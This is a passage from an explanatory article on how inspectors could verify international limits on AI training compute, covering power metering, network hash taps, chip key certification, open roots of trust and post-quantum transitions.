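- At that rate, 10^24 operations take 10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

Gloria Z rounds this to 100 days. The 10^24 operations are the "strict threshold" in MIRI's proposed treaty, which is a cautious limit. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, and the EU's AI Act sets its threshold for models with systemic risk at around 10^25. GPUs rarely reach their top speed during training, and at 40% of that speed the undeclared work would take about 289 days.

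By the same arithmetic, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.3% of this data centre's computing capacity to rule out 10^24 hidden operations in a year. For a site with 100,000 GPUs, the margin falls to 0.03%.

### Meters, network taps and spot checks

Most proposals therefore add evidence from outside the operator's software. One source is electricity, since training and inference draw power in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests declarations against the current flowing into an NVIDIA H200. It cites a set of recordings from the same type of GPU during training, inference and non-AI work. Some of the recordings contain training hidden within declared inference.

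Metering each GPU makes small power draws easier to detect than metering the whole building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. On that basis, 1% of the example site draws about 100 kilowatts, which inspectors using a single building meter would have to distinguish from ordinary changes in the site's demand. Gloria Z is unsure how much detail such power signals can provide.

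Network traffic is another source. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on every data cable between the AI machines and the outside world.

1. The device hashes everything that enters or leaves, and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator keeps the original data.
2. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of what the inspectors receive. The operator can check that it contains nothing but hashes.
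3. The device also replaces some technical fields in the traffic with random numbers. Both sides commit to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.
4. The inspectors later pick hashes at random. The operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks the result without showing the data to the inspectors.

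In this design, the two sides do not have to trust the same processor, because each can observe the other's equipment. This is an advantage over attestation when the sides are rival governments.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that just 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of detecting false records even if only one record in a thousand were false, however much traffic the site handles.

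But sampling a log can only expose false entries, not missing ones. The network device helps because it creates a record whether or not the operator declares the job. If an undeclared job sent its results through the cable, the device would record a hash that the operator would have to explain. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device makes it harder to get results out but does not directly prevent undeclared computing inside the data centre. It also depends on physical monitoring of the site to rule out other connections. Nobody has yet tested the full design, and Cankaya and colleagues want security specialists to attack it before anyone relies on it.

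Inspectors could also challenge the GPUs. In one test that Gloria Z describes, a GPU must quickly compute something from the model weights it is supposed to be holding. If the weights are not in its memory, it cannot answer in time. Counters inside the chip could record how much work it does, but they may also reveal information about users' data. No one has settled on a combination of these measures that limits hidden computing tightly enough, even at a site inspectors know about.

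Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about known sites because, as a last resort, the agreement can require the operator to switch off any chips that measurements leave in doubt and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This would work technically, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. A government might well object to losing a valuable data centre because of an inconclusive measurement.

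### Chips outside the declared sites

The undeclared 1% could be in another building. A hundred similar GPUs there would also perform 10^17 operations a second and reach the threshold in 116 days, and no attestation from the declared machines would reveal them.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus more on controlling known sites than on finding hidden ones. The researchers think finding hidden chips will become impractical before the other parts of an agreement do. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, partly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones.

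Public records also leave large gaps. The research group Epoch AI located data centres housing about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a thorough search would find more. Of these 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, without naming owners, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

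New chips are easier to track than existing ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared site. Hidden stocks from before the agreement would still exist, though, and Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards.

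*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also concludes that checks on chip use cannot rule out research in small secret data centres. It argues that they are still useful because the largest data centres would almost certainly be monitored, so a violator could not use them to apply a secretly developed method.

### Who certifies the keys

Inspectors who receive 10,000 valid attestations are trusting the vendor that 10,000 genuine chips produced them. Each AMD processor derives a signing key, and AMD certifies the public half. On Intel's processors, a protected Intel program creates the signing key, which is then signed with a second key that Intel has certified for that processor. Each NVIDIA H100 generates an attestation key from its own identity. Each of the three certificate chains ends at a root key that the chip's vendor controls.

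Whoever controls a vendor's signing authority could therefore certify a key that belongs to no chip. Reports signed with that key would appear to come from a real machine and would pass every check described so far, including the nonce and the certificate chain. DigiNotar's intruder could similarly issue false certificates for websites, but a website's owner can at least recognise a certificate that they did not order.

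Outsiders can verify the chain of certificates, check which ones the vendor has revoked and read whatever firmware it has published. They cannot see how the vendor guards its root key, whether it kept copies of secrets it put into chips, or whether each certificate belongs to a real chip. Gloria Z points out that if an auditor were let into the vendor's factory, outsiders would just have to trust the auditor instead, and considers the vendors' role in generating and certifying keys the biggest unanswered question.

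A public log of hardware certificates, modelled on Certificate Transparency, would help if inspectors refused any chip whose certificate was missing from it. Someone would still have to match the entries to physical chips, for instance by visiting the data centre and counting them.

Somebody other than the vendor could also certify the chip. CHIPS Alliance (2026), an open-hardware group, describes work by engineers at Google and AMD that would let data-centre operators and their customers issue their own certificates to hardware. An inspectorate could in principle do the same. But the new certificate would be issued on the basis of the chip's existing attested identity, so a false vendor identity could lead to a false second one. The inspectorate would therefore need to issue its certificate with the chip physically present, and then seal the machine.

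### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Trusting a chip vendor is difficult partly because vendors keep their security hardware secret. OpenTitan and Caliptra are roots of trust whose designs anyone can read. OpenTitan is a separate security chip, while Caliptra is a block that manufacturers build into a larger processor.

Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that commercially available Chromebooks contained OpenTitan chips, made by the Taiwanese company Nuvoton. Google expected to deploy the chips in its data centres later that year. Anyone can have the design manufactured, so a government that distrusts Nuvoton could order chips from a factory it prefers.

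Outsiders can also test the finished chip. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes how a German laboratory worked with Google and lowRISC, the nonprofit that maintains the design, to attack production chips with lasers and measure the signals they leaked. The test programs are public, so another country's laboratory could repeat the measurements. Such tests show how well the samples resist attack, but not whether every chip in a data centre matches the samples.

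Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded Caliptra in 2022. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), written for Microsoft, reports that each release comes with its code, documentation and test results, and that outside companies review it. CHIPS Alliance lists commitments to use Caliptra in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server processors, and Microsoft's 2025 description of Azure's hardware security includes it. These are statements about product plans, so an inspector would have to find out which chips in a particular data centre contain it.

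In processors that include it, Caliptra opens only a small part of the design to inspection. The complete Caliptra block has about 1.64 million logic gates, while a large AI chip has tens of billions of transistors. Caliptra can measure firmware and protect an identity key, but the memory encryption that TEE.fail and DDRop attacked is elsewhere on the chip. People also still have to trust whoever certifies the keys, which would be AMD's signing authority if AMD signs the certificate of a processor containing Caliptra.

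### Factories, enclosures and keys that nobody chose

A published design is useful only if the factory makes what the design describes. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to check this at each stage from design to production. It finds that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends combining several. These checks matter more than they do for software, because nobody can patch a malicious change in the silicon after delivery.

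Some chips can generate their own keys, so the vendor does not have to choose a key, burn it in and promise to delete its copy. These chips contain a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that turns each chip's tiny physical differences from other chips into a number that only that chip can reproduce. The chip uses this number to regenerate its key when needed. Commercial versions exist. EconoTimes' *PUFsecurity’s PUFrt Gains OCP Approval With Two Low-Severity Findings* (2026) reports that a security company reviewed one in July and found only two minor weaknesses.

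A PUF makes it harder for the vendor to keep a copy of a genuine chip's key, but the vendor could still generate a key on an ordinary computer and certify it as a chip's key. To prevent that, inspectors would have to watch each chip produce its public key at the factory and record the key themselves.

A more ambitious remedy is verification hardware that does not rely on the AI chip's own security. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes placing each AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure beside a separate "guarantee processor". If someone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the keys and could disable the chip. One version in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) requires no trust in the AI chip's internal workings. According to that paper, it is enough for verification if tampering with many devices would leave evidence.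 This is a weaker requirement, although in the example only 1% of the devices matter. Every party to the agreement must also be satisfied with the supply chain for the enclosures and guarantee processors.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that custom verification chips will take six to ten years, and that an open design that several countries must first agree on will take longer. They also see vendor-owned chips as a liability for international agreements. Their alternative combines zero-knowledge proofs with network taps that belong to the auditor. They expect a proof of concept for it sooner, but they list 13 unsolved problems. The design covers only the initial training of "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. It does not yet cover the sparse models common among today's leading systems, or the reinforcement learning that follows initial training.

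### When several vendors must agree

Governments could also avoid depending on any one vendor. The inspectors' own program, which compares network hashes with declared jobs, could run on three machines, each with protected hardware from a different vendor. The inspectors would accept a result only if all three machines attested to the same program and gave the same answer. One sound machine would be enough to expose a false result, as with attestable builds on several vendors' hardware, so rival governments would not have to trust the same vendor.

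For secrecy, the effect is the opposite. Every machine has to read the data in order to process it, so one broken vendor is enough to expose it. If each vendor independently has a probability p of being compromised, n vendors let a false result through with probability p^n, but leak secrets with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 10%, an invented figure, the results are:

| Vendors that must agree | Chance that a false result passes | Chance that secrets leak |
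|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |

The rule also lets any vendor block a true result, even through a single faulty machine. Accepting any two matching answers out of three would avoid this, but it would raise the chance of a false result to 2.8% without making leaks less likely.

This arrangement suits programs that handle little secret information, such as a meter or a hash checker, but it is a poor choice for a laboratory's unreleased weights. Running a large model this way would also be difficult, because different chips round numbers differently and their outputs would not match exactly. Putting one vendor's processor and another's GPU in the same server is a weaker arrangement, since the GPU's report may depend on the processor's, as TEE.fail showed.

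The table assumes that vendors fail independently, but they may not. DDRop exploited the same missing protection in Intel's and AMD's products, and many vendors depend on TSMC's factories. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so one government could pressure all three. Gloria Z thinks that relying only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable in a treaty. An agreement between the United States and China would need at least one chip that China trusts, and American inspectors would have to accept it as one of the machines whose results must match.

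### Keys that outlive their cryptography

Requiring several vendors gives no protection if they all use the same signature scheme and it fails. In their joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses their researchers had found lie in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell from the statement whether the weaknesses affect any attestation key. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, because those rely on different mathematics.

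Both companies have brought forward their plans to move their own systems to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027, and plan to move critical systems earlier. Three days earlier, they joined six other companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, in supporting the US government's call for a faster transition, according to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

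Software can switch to a new cryptographic algorithm through an update, but keys and circuits fixed in silicon are slow to replace. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the main limits of protected hardware. If a chip's built-in cryptography becomes obsolete, the chip itself has to be replaced. Microsoft needed years to replace even a few secure boot certificates, which are data rather than circuits.

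Post-quantum attestation is arriving more slowly than post-quantum secure boot. The OpenTitan chips on sale in 2026 can use a post-quantum signature to check the software they start. Google plans post-quantum attestation for the second generation, which is still in development. Until then, someone who could forge the older signatures might forge a chip's attestation report even though its secure boot still worked. Caliptra 2.1, released in October 2025, includes circuits for two post-quantum standards, ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for key exchange. These circuits will protect only new processors built with that version, not the servers already in data centres.

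Microsoft engineers are also working on a way for chips with Caliptra to generate a new identity and certificates from secrets that never leave the chip. This could make it easier to retire a certificate without scrapping the hardware. But old chips would still lack the circuits for new cryptographic algorithms, so an agreement that relied on attestation would have to state how soon operators must replace obsolete chips and what inspectors may accept in the meantime.
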